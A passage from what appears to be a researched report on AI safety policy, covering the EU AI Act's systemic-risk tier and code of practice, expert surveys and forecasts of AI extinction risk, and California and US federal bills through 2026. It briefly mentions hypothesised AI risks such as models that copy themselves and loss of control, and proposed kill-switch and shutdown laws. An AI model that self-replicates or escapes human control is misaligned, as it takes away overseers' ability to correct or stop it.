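Spain tried again on 28 November, when the Council of the EU circulated a draft that merged the Council's and Parliament's approaches. The draft gave the top tier its present name, general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A model would be in this tier if its training took more than 10^26 operations or if it had at least 10,000 business users in the EU. The tier's duties were much like those in the final Act, and developers could show compliance by following a code of practice. The list of developers' duties no longer included the vetted testers.

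Much of this vocabulary came from other EU laws. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces parts of the final rules to the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulate large online platforms. The Digital Services Act already required platforms to assess "systemic risks", and the Digital Markets Act used the figure of 10,000 business users. Spain may have copied the compute figure from Biden's order, which was four weeks old by then and used the same number. The codes were a partial concession to the companies and governments that had wanted voluntary rules.

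France, Germany and Italy still did not support the Spanish approach when ambassadors prepared to discuss it on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. Negotiators nevertheless reached a deal on the whole Act a week later, which kept the tier and cut the compute threshold to 10^25. It is unclear who asked for the cut. Outside estimates placed GPT-4 below the November figure but above the final one. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024) listed eight models that appeared to exceed 10^25 when the Act entered into force.

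Bommasani and colleagues also counted 25 requirements for general-purpose models, most of which require developers to give information to officials or other companies. The only information developers must give the public is a summary of the training data. The few requirements to address risks apply almost entirely to the top tier. The group had proposed two tiers that December, but it wanted to sort models by their effect on the market. It also asked for independent auditors to have access, without success.

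The safety field's ideas are easiest to see in the Act's preamble. Recital 110 lists risks that "international approaches" had identified, including loss of control, help with weapons, and models that copy themselves. The list closely follows a code of conduct that the G7 countries published on 30 October 2023, which resembles the White House commitments of that July. The preamble therefore probably drew on the G7 code. As with the White House commitments, its only link to ARC's self-replication tests is a resemblance.

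### Was it worth joining a large bill?

Advocates of rules for general-purpose AI had much less work to do because the bill was still open to amendment. It already had a timetable, fines and political support, and the argument over Slovenia's proposal to exclude general-purpose AI had given legislators a term and a place in the text to amend. The rules have also lasted longer than Biden's order, since no single politician can revoke them. A developer that breaks them can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

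Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, thought that defending the Act did safety advocates a lot of political harm. They had mainly wanted the general-purpose rules, which Leicht considered valuable. But when the whole Act seemed likely to fail in late 2023, they had to help save it, including many provisions that industry and right-wing parties disliked. Opponents could then portray them as people who wanted to slow everything down. Leicht also thought the fight had left the French government determined to obstruct safety efforts, and would have preferred advocates to concentrate on building bodies like AISI.

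This argument is persuasive about the political downside, but less so about the alternative. The EU's AI Office got its powers over general-purpose models from the Act, so advocates could hardly have had the same institution without it. They also didn't choose the timing. If they had waited to get involved until the dangers were more obvious, France, Germany and Italy might well have kept foundation models out of the Act, and the next chance to legislate could have been years away.

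### The code of practice

The Act left the details of the top tier to a code of practice, which gave safety researchers much more influence than they had over the law itself. In 2024 the AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Three working groups produced the chapter on safety and security. Their chairs were Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The six vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung, lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, once the British government's only researcher in frontier AI. Rishi Bommasani, lead author of the Stanford paper on foundation models, was a vice-chair of the transparency group.

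This is direct use, because an official body chose people from the field to write an official text. Some of them, such as Bengio and Anderljung, had worked on AI risk before ChatGPT. Their influence shows in the chapter, published in July 2025. Developers who sign it must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. NIST had left loss of control out of its list a year earlier. The chapter also brought back some of the outside testing that Spain had dropped. Signatories must use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

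The drafters were under pressure from technology companies. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that large technology companies succeeded in weakening the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

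### Enforcement and delay

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers until a year later. As of December 2026, it is too soon to judge how firmly the Commission will use its power to fine. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed revising the Act to delay the rules on high-risk uses by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The delay didn't cover the duties for general-purpose AI, but governments used the revision to bargain over who would enforce the law. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* describes a draft from the Cypriot presidency that limited the AI Office's powers. Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* reports that the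 2026 agreement lists cases in which national authorities keep control, even when one company makes both the model and the product built on it.

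## Surveys, forecasts and trend data used by policymakers

Officials writing AI rules in the US and Europe wanted to know how many experts feared a catastrophe, how quickly training runs were growing, and when AI might match people at most kinds of work. These basic numbers were in dispute. By 2022, AI Impacts had surveyed researchers twice, the research group Epoch had begun a record of training compute, and several forecasters had published dates for when AI might match people. The quality of this work varied a lot, and the figure that became most famous was reported without several of its qualifications.

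### What AI Impacts asked

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. It stopped accepting replies to the 2022 survey on 3 August and published *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* the next day, almost four months before ChatGPT came out. Safety researchers were already citing the 2016 survey. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long research agenda, cited it to show that most respondents expected human-level machines within a century.

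In each survey, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that machines would one day be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it called "high-level machine intelligence". Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

In 2022 the group added two more direct questions and gave each to a random subset of respondents. One asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The other asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome. In 2023 the group added a version of the first question limited to the next 100 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023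 results.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers contacted | 1,634 | about 4,271 | about 20,000 |
| Replies | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of extinction or disempowerment | not asked | 5% (149 people) | 5% (1,321 people) |
| The same, from failure to control AI | not asked | 10% (162 people) | 10% (661 people) |
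| The same, within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% (655 people) |
| Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

A median of 5% means that the researcher in the middle gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance, not that 5% of researchers expect one. AI Impacts tried to prevent this confusion in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* Views varied widely in 2022, when a quarter of respondents gave such an outcome no chance and 48% gave it at least a 10% chance.

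### From half of the respondents to half of the field

By late May 2023, AI Impacts had listed nine press articles that cited the 2022 survey, five of them in *The New York Times*. One was a March essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two technology critics, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. They wrote that the survey had covered over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies, and that half had given at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe. In a popular talk that month, Harris and Raskin simplified this to say that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct because they can't control AI.

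The control question went to 162 people, so "half" was about 81. Those surveyed qualified by publishing at one of two conferences, not by working for a leading company. The question also covered severe disempowerment, which the talk left out. Five in six of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not reply.

AI Impacts chose the 162 at random from its respondents, so their answers should be within about eight percentage points of what the whole group would have said. A year later, 51% of 661 people gave a probability of at least 10% on the same question. "Half of those who replied" was therefore about right, although Harris and Raskin used the question wording that produced the highest figure. On the other three questions in 2023, the share was between 38% and 47%. Generalizing from the respondents to all AI researchers is a bigger problem than the small sample.

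Reporters made other mistakes with the 2023 results. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* gave 5% as the chance that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but the median on the control question was 10%. IFLScience called the 5% a mean. The means were higher, at 14% to 19%, because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers.

### Who replied, and to what

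Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to answer. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She suspected that those who replied were more junior, or more eager to be heard.

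Katja Grace, who led the surveys, answered such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and offered $50. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so the extinction questions didn't drive many people away. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median estimate of 5%. On Mitchell's point, Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the estimates.

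Grace also found some response bias. Women replied at about two-thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers contacted. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely to reply, and they were more worried than average.

The result for people who had barely considered the subject is Grace's best evidence, since AI safety enthusiasts can't have produced it. It is also a slight problem for the survey, because a probability of extinction from someone who can't remember thinking about the question isn't very informative.

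The effects of question wording are harder to dismiss. The median probability given for extinction through loss of control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI in general, even though the first is one form of the second and so can't be more likely. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that the gap was due to chance, or that a more specific story sounds more plausible. The same gap appeared in 2023 with far more respondents, so chance is a poor explanation. Forecasts of dates were just as sensitive to wording. Respondents in 2023 gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116.

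In another study, college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. Grace replied that someone who really meant 0.0001% would have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is reasonable, and AI researchers are probably more comfortable with numbers than most people. Still, many respondents may not have had a settled figure in mind before they were asked.

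An official could safely have concluded that worry about extinction was common among AI researchers, but not that the risk was 5%. Grace doesn't claim much more; she thinks the surveys mainly refute the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. The UK's Government Office for Science was similarly cautious. In a paper published in October 2023, ahead of the Bletchley summit, it wrote that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI.

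Newspapers clearly used the AI Impacts surveys, but no known law or government commitment is based on the survey figures. The only known link to policy is that ministers began to say things similar to what researchers had told AI Impacts.

### Later surveys

A team at University College London got different results when it surveyed more than 4,200 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, and only 9% saw more risks than benefits. Only 3% named existential risk as their greatest concern, the team reported in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

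This is compatible with AI Impacts' results. A researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about something likelier, and 86% of AI Impacts' respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The London survey also had a response rate of 4%, according to Grace, which raises even stronger doubts about whether its respondents were representative.

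*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read about it.

Opinion may have moved further since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 38% preferred faster progress. The questions differ, so wording may again explain some of the change.

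### Epoch's record of training compute

Epoch grew out of *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (February 2022), which covered 121 important systems going back to 1952. Lennart Heim, a co-author of the paper, later argued for compute thresholds.

The researchers could estimate a system's training compute in two ways. If they knew the size of the model and the amount of training data, they could count the operations. Otherwise, they could work from the hardware:

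training compute ≈ number of chips × top speed × share of that speed in use × training time

If a company runs 1,000 chips for 30 days (2.6 million seconds), and each chip achieves a third of its peak 3 × 10^14 operations a second, the total is about 2.6 × 10^23 operations. The fraction of peak speed achieved is often a guess, and the other figures are too when a company keeps its methods secret. Epoch's outside estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^25 operations.

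Training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months before deep learning took off around 2010, and every 4 to 9 months afterward. The later range is wide, equivalent to growth of 2.5-fold to 8-fold a year. A six-month doubling time means 4-fold annual growth, while OpenAI's 2018 estimate of 3.4 months implied more than 11-fold. Over four years, the slower of these two rates multiplies compute by 256 and the faster by about 18,000, so an official who relied on OpenAI's 2018 chart could have been badly misled. Epoch's later work supported the slower rate. In 2024, Epoch estimated that training compute for the largest models was growing four to five times a year.

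Of the three sources, Epoch's work on compute growth has the clearest official use. The interim International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, cited it directly in May 2024. The only known link between Epoch's work and the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a resemblance, since nobody has documented which estimate of GPT-4's compute, if any, the negotiators used.

### The forecasts available in 2022

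In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy produced the best-known forecast from a model. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a system comparable to a human brain, and then when someone could afford it. This "biological anchors" method gave a median date of 2052 for AI that would transform the economy. By 2022 Cotra's own median was 2040. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared such forecasts in the peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in October 2025. Some models gave dates after 2100. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, had a median of 2039 in 2023 and 2031 by 2025. The forecasts use different definitions of the event, but that can't account for a spread of more than 60 years.

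Surveys also produced more than one estimate of the danger. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, reported a median estimate of a 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists, 36% of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, although only about 5% of those eligible took part.

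A tournament held in 2022 compared AI experts with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The organisers published the figures in July 2023, too late for that spring's newspaper articles. Reporters in March 2023 already had figures of 2%, 5% and 10% to quote, and the higher ones got much more attention.

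No known policy from the surge of policymaking after ChatGPT is based on a date forecast by Metaculus or the biological anchors report. Governments' growing sense of urgency at most resembled those forecasts.

### How the predictions turned out

Earlier results had already given reason to doubt forecasters' judgement. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid a group of forecasters to predict how well AI would do on standard tests. They expected the best model to score about 13% on a set of competition maths problems by June 2022, but it scored 50%.

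*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of more recent forecasts, including Todd's own, and found that most had again underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public expected the least progress. AI experts were more accurate but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
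|---|---|---|
| Researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey: AI solves a major open maths problem | about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd: best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters: length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

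Todd's explanation is that progress had sped up in 2024 and many people, including Todd, half expected it to slow down again. Todd chose which predictions to score, so the sample isn't neutral. Most forecasters did correctly predict that AI would have little effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

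At least one well-known forecast instead overestimated the pace of progress, though it was still more accurate than most. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI progressing towards superintelligence within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described, and later raised the estimate to about 75%.

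A minister who accepted the 2022 survey's date of 2060 would have thought there was plenty of time. Epoch's growth rate was a much safer guide because it came from measuring training runs that had already happened. People who misjudged the speed of AI progress could also have misjudged its danger, so the extinction estimates could be too high or too low.

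## What the AI safety field had not prepared

The surge also surprised people who had worried about AI for years. When officials started asking them for policies in early 2023, they had many arguments that AI was dangerous but very few proposals a legislator could introduce. Many of them said so that year on the field's online forums, often bluntly.

### What insiders said in 2023

One participant wrote that "until recently governance people had very few policy asks for government". They knew of someone who had been gaining influence inside the US government but quit to do research, because the field had almost no policies for someone in that position to ask for.

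A researcher at an AI company, who had chosen to advise decision-makers in private, had expected AI safety to become mainstream eventually but was surprised by how suddenly it did. The researcher had imagined that the field's requests would grow gradually as it convinced more people, and with better foresight would have wanted more "huge asks" ready.

Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, thought the field was short of good concrete proposals, not public support, which he expected to grow anyway as AI improved. He argued that progress in AI had created a great deal of political will without effort from the field, and that the best the field had done with it was to call for a six-month pause. Calling for mandatory safety tests for companies wasn't enough, because someone had to describe the tests.

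Others replied that many laws start out vague and leave regulators to work out the details, and that the US government could find out how to monitor computing power if it really wanted to. Executive Order 14110 gives this view some support, since it left much of the detail to agencies, but the White House still turned to RAND for drafts.

The field had also done little to prepare for talking to the public. Around 2019, staff at the Future of Humanity Institute foresaw that the split between AI safety and AI ethics might turn into an open fight. They had specific ideas for preventing it, such as having each group attend the other's conferences, but nobody had time to carry them out. An effort to find and test good ways to explain extreme risks to the public also failed for lack of staff.

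Ties to conservatives were weak too. Much of the field's access in Washington came through the Biden White House. Some Republicans were interested, though. The Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* lists principles for regulating AI that Senator Josh Hawley published in June 2023, and a framework on extreme AI risks that Mitt Romney and other senators published in April 2024. Critics later said that safety groups should have insisted on sponsors from both parties, which an executive order can't have.

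### Was the criticism fair?

The most common defence was that the field had been tiny, so every new project took someone away from an existing one. A former member of the Oxford institute thought that Toby Ord's book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, had been a better use of time than anything the critics proposed, because people at the United Nations had read it.

Others objected that this criticism relied on hindsight. They said that for 15 years voters had cared far more about the economy and health care than about AI, with no sign that this would change. They also said a detailed plan would have needed updating every couple of years.

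Some people denied that the field had failed. Hendrycks had spent much of 2022 on outreach, another researcher had run a YouTube channel on AI safety since 2017, and by mid-2023 the British government was spending millions of pounds on the subject. One participant in Washington had met about a hundred people who worked on AI policy, most of whom had started before 2022. But another participant thought that hardly any of them had the job of working out which policies would reduce the risk of extinction. They were trying to become influential first and hoped to find out later what to ask for.

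Policy ideas did exist before 2023. *AI policy ideas*, an online reading list, includes proposals from 2020 and 2021 for making AI developers' claims easier to check. A researcher who began collecting ideas in mid-2022 had 443 by early 2023, many from private Google Docs. A Senate aide couldn't have found most of these or turned them into a bill.

Without hindsight, hardly anyone could have known that the surge would begin in November 2022, but that is a less convincing defense for the missing text. A short draft law on reporting AI accidents would have been useful whenever governments became interested, and it would have taken very little work to write.

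### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

The best single record of what the field had to offer is *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), a list published on 17 April 2023. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy and sat on Anthropic's board, published it because many people had been asking him for policies. Two years earlier he had written that it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly help. He now favoured a dozen policies, but warned that as far as he knew nobody had worked out any of them in enough detail for immediate use. Experts had begun drafting details for most of them.

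The table compares his list with public federal and state measures. "Adopted" means a binding text does most of what he asked for, and "partly" means a text or programme does some of it.

| Muehlhauser's idea | End of 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Control exports of frontier models | Not adopted | Not adopted. The Commerce Department issued a rule on model weights in January 2025 and dropped it that May. |
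| 2. Require security features on advanced chips | Not adopted | Not adopted. The Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill, would require location checks. |
| 3. Track advanced chips and license large clusters | Partly. Order 14110, section 4.2(a)(ii): owners report large clusters. | Not adopted. Trump revoked the order. |
| 4. Track and license the development of frontier models | Partly. Section 4.2(a)(i): developers report large training runs. | Not adopted. California's SB 53 requires reports on release, not a licence to train. |
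| 5. Require strong information security | Partly. Section 4.2(a)(i): developers report their security measures. | Partly. SB 53 (Business and Professions Code, section 22757.12): large developers publish and follow their own security practices. |
| 6. Require testing, some of it by independent auditors | Partly. Section 4.2(a)(i): developers report red-team results. | Partly. SB 53, same section: large developers explain how they test and use outside assessors. No audit duty. |
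| 7. Fund particular kinds of alignment research | Partly. National Science Foundation grants from 2023. | Partly. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommends work on interpretability and control. |
| 8. Fund defensive security research | Partly. A Pentagon research agency's AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023. | Partly. The challenge ended in 2025, but general security research continues. |
| 9. Let companies cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law | Not adopted | Not adopted |
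| 10. Require reports of AI incidents | Not adopted for frontier models | Adopted in California. SB 53, section 22757.13. |
| 11. Clarify developers' liability | Not adopted | Partly. California's AB 316: a defendant can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. |
| 12. Create ways to shut down clusters and training runs quickly | Not adopted | Not adopted |

At the end of 2024, six of the ideas had some counterpart, but four of those depended on Biden's short-lived executive order. Six still had a counterpart in December 2026, mostly because California had passed its own laws. Only incident reporting had become a full legal duty, perhaps because drafters could copy it from the aviation and data-breach rules that Muehlhauser gave as examples.

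He said that none of the ideas were original, so none of this shows that anyone used his list. The table may also understate what the federal government does in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

### Why so few people had planned for sudden attention

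Many early AI safety researchers expected powerful AI to arrive abruptly. In a common scenario from the 2000s, one brilliant programmer would make a breakthrough in a basement, and the system would then rapidly improve itself. There would be no long period in which ordinary people used AI and politicians worried about it. Lobbying therefore seemed pointless, because Congress couldn't regulate a programmer it didn't know about. The success of very large models made this scenario less plausible after 2020, but by then the field had spent years on other work.

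Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* made a related argument. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Three-quarters of people who were alone reported the smoke, but only a tenth did when two actors sat beside them and ignored it. A fire alarm is useful largely because people know they won't look silly if they leave when it sounds. Yudkowsky argued that no event would give people that assurance about AI. Leading researchers might still think human-level AI was decades away shortly before someone built it, so people who waited for an agreed signal would wait too long.

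Taken literally, Yudkowsky's essay is a reason to prepare early. But some readers concluded that governments would never recognize the danger in time, so nobody would need draft laws. In 2023 one of these readers changed their mind and decided that the essay's basic idea was false, because AI had visibly alarmed a good number of people. The extinction statement also worked a little like an alarm by making it respectable to speak up. Yudkowsky's narrower point has held up better, since experts still disagree about how close the danger is.

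Many people in the field also disliked politics. Those around Yudkowsky's institute often thought it made clear thinking harder, and some discouraged campaigns aimed at a mass audience. Forum members objected that a mid-2022 contest for short, persuasive arguments about AI risk was too much like political advocacy. The contest's organisers thought nearly all the entries were poor.

Funders had their own reasons for caution. A wasted research grant usually does little harm, but bad lobbying can turn an issue partisan or produce a law that is hard to fix. American tax law also limits how much lobbying a charity can do, and donors can't deduct gifts to groups that exist mainly to lobby. Some policy specialists thought funders were too cautious in waiting for better ideas before paying anyone to meet officials. In their view, people learn to design policies partly by talking to those who would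 have to carry them out.

### Three researchers for every advocate

Jason Green-Lowe made the most detailed case that funders had got the balance wrong. He ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group founded in 2023 that lobbied for strict AI safety laws. In two years its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides. It closed in 2025 after most of the field's large donors declined to fund it.

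In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts, Green-Lowe estimated that the field had three researchers for every advocate. He used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles to count the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on US AI governance and 55.75 advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. He left out technical researchers, government employees and the ten people at his own organisation. Counting all ten as advocates lowers the ratio to 3.1, and also counting Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers raises it to 3.4. He didn't publish the list, so outsiders can't check his classifications. The count also dates from 2025, after the field's policy staff had grown about fivefold, so it is weak evidence about 2022.

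Green-Lowe argued for reversing the ratio because a small team benefits less from support than a large one. He compared governance research to surveying, because he thought it changes the world mainly by making advocates more effective. A surveyor who makes builders 10% more productive is worth 100 extra builders on a site with 1,000, but only a fifth of a builder on a site with two.

That assumption is open to doubt. The British taskforce and the EU's AI Office recruited researchers directly, and NIST took suggestions from a few Berkeley academics who simply wrote letters. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024) argued that governments couldn't carry out existing proposals properly without more technical work, for instance on how to track changes to a system after its release. Green-Lowe had an interest in the conclusion, since he was raising money for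 an advocacy group. A former colleague blamed the closure partly on the group's own mistakes, such as hiring too quickly, and admitted that nobody knew how much it had achieved.

Green-Lowe also listed eleven "orphaned policies", research proposals that nobody had turned into usable text or promoted. In 2020, for example, GovAI suggested that AI companies promise to share extraordinary profits with humanity. The proposal included a table of rates, like tax brackets, but five years later nobody had written the clause that a company would add to its charter. At least 30 countries had called for a ban on autonomous weapons, but Green-Lowe knew of none that had drafted the treaty.

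Some of these ideas may lack champions for good reasons. Green-Lowe acknowledged that it would be hard to persuade an administration sceptical of immigration to ease visas for AI researchers. Congress also has its own lawyers to polish a bill once a member wants one. Still, drafting a law can reveal problems that writing a research paper doesn't. While writing a model law, Green-Lowe's staff had to decide which department would enforce it. They learned that NIST didn't want the job, and concluded that the Commerce Department needed a new regulatory office. Romney proposed one in December 2024, though nobody has documented a link between the two.

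### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the first full American bill aimed mainly at catastrophes from frontier AI to reach a governor. State senator Scott Wiener published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill in February 2024, more than 14 months after ChatGPT came out. Its three outside sponsors were the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power. The bill probably drew on earlier safety work, since the Center and its arguments existed before ChatGPT, but the bill's text was written afterward.

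The original bill would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take precautions against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. They would also have had to include a way to shut the model down and certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. A new state agency would have overseen them, and the attorney general could have sued before any harm occurred.

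Wiener weakened the bill several times. He added the $100 million cost condition and limited developers' responsibility for models that other people had heavily modified. In August 2024, after criticism from Anthropic, he removed the new agency and the threat of perjury charges, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before a disaster. The bill would now require developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.

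Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. Some opponents thought AI regulation should be left to the federal government, and others feared that companies would stop releasing models for anyone to download and modify. Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill, which passed both houses comfortably.

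Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for something risky. He wrote that smaller models might be just as dangerous and that the law could give people a false sense of security. This is the main objection to compute thresholds, and the bill did not answer it.

Newsom convened a group of experts, and *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes how their recommendations shaped SB 53 in July 2025. Wiener kept the written safety plans from the earlier drafting but gave up the shutdown requirement and the annual outside audits.

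### The federal bills of 2026

Congress did much less. In December 2025, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. The mood changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was better at hacking than any before it.

In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Industry, civil society and labour groups all found reasons to oppose it, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Many of the objections concerned pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework so far for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good without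 a narrower pre-emption clause.

*Congress moves at tech pace* noted that Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing it. Writing a bill had become much easier than passing one. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The Senate had bills to require a kill switch, ban superintelligence and make AI safer, but no timetable for voting on any of them, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Anthropic was circulating its own draft, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considered weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

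By 4 December, Congress had three serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backers | Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Republican Celeste Maloy | Democrat Adam Schiff | Democrat Lori Trahan |
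| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its backers had published only an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks. The act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and, in effect, forbid fully automated AI research. But most of the measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time at the current pace of progress.

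Bill text is no longer generally in short supply, but some hard details remain unsettled. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one governance blueprint, pointed out that the blueprint reduced liability for severe harms to a single principle. That principle still had to be turned into a standard a court could apply. Policymakers also had to decide whether to pay for a new industry of private assessors or have the government test models itself, which might be quicker with only about five leading developers.

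Advocates are also less scarce now. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to the Senate from at least 18 organisations. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The signatories included all three sponsors of SB 1047 and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

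The main thing missing now is votes. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, expected none of the bills to pass in 2026 and thought even a Democratic Congress would need some Republican support. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Obernolte, who co-wrote the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised version, which no longer overrides stronger state laws.

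## Reputational costs of earlier ties and claims

The AI safety field's history probably makes Republican votes harder to win. Effective altruism had supplied much of the field's money, many of its staff and a network of friends, including some in the White House. These ties had helped the field gain access, but between late 2022 and late 2024 five episodes helped opponents use them against it.

### The collapse of FTX

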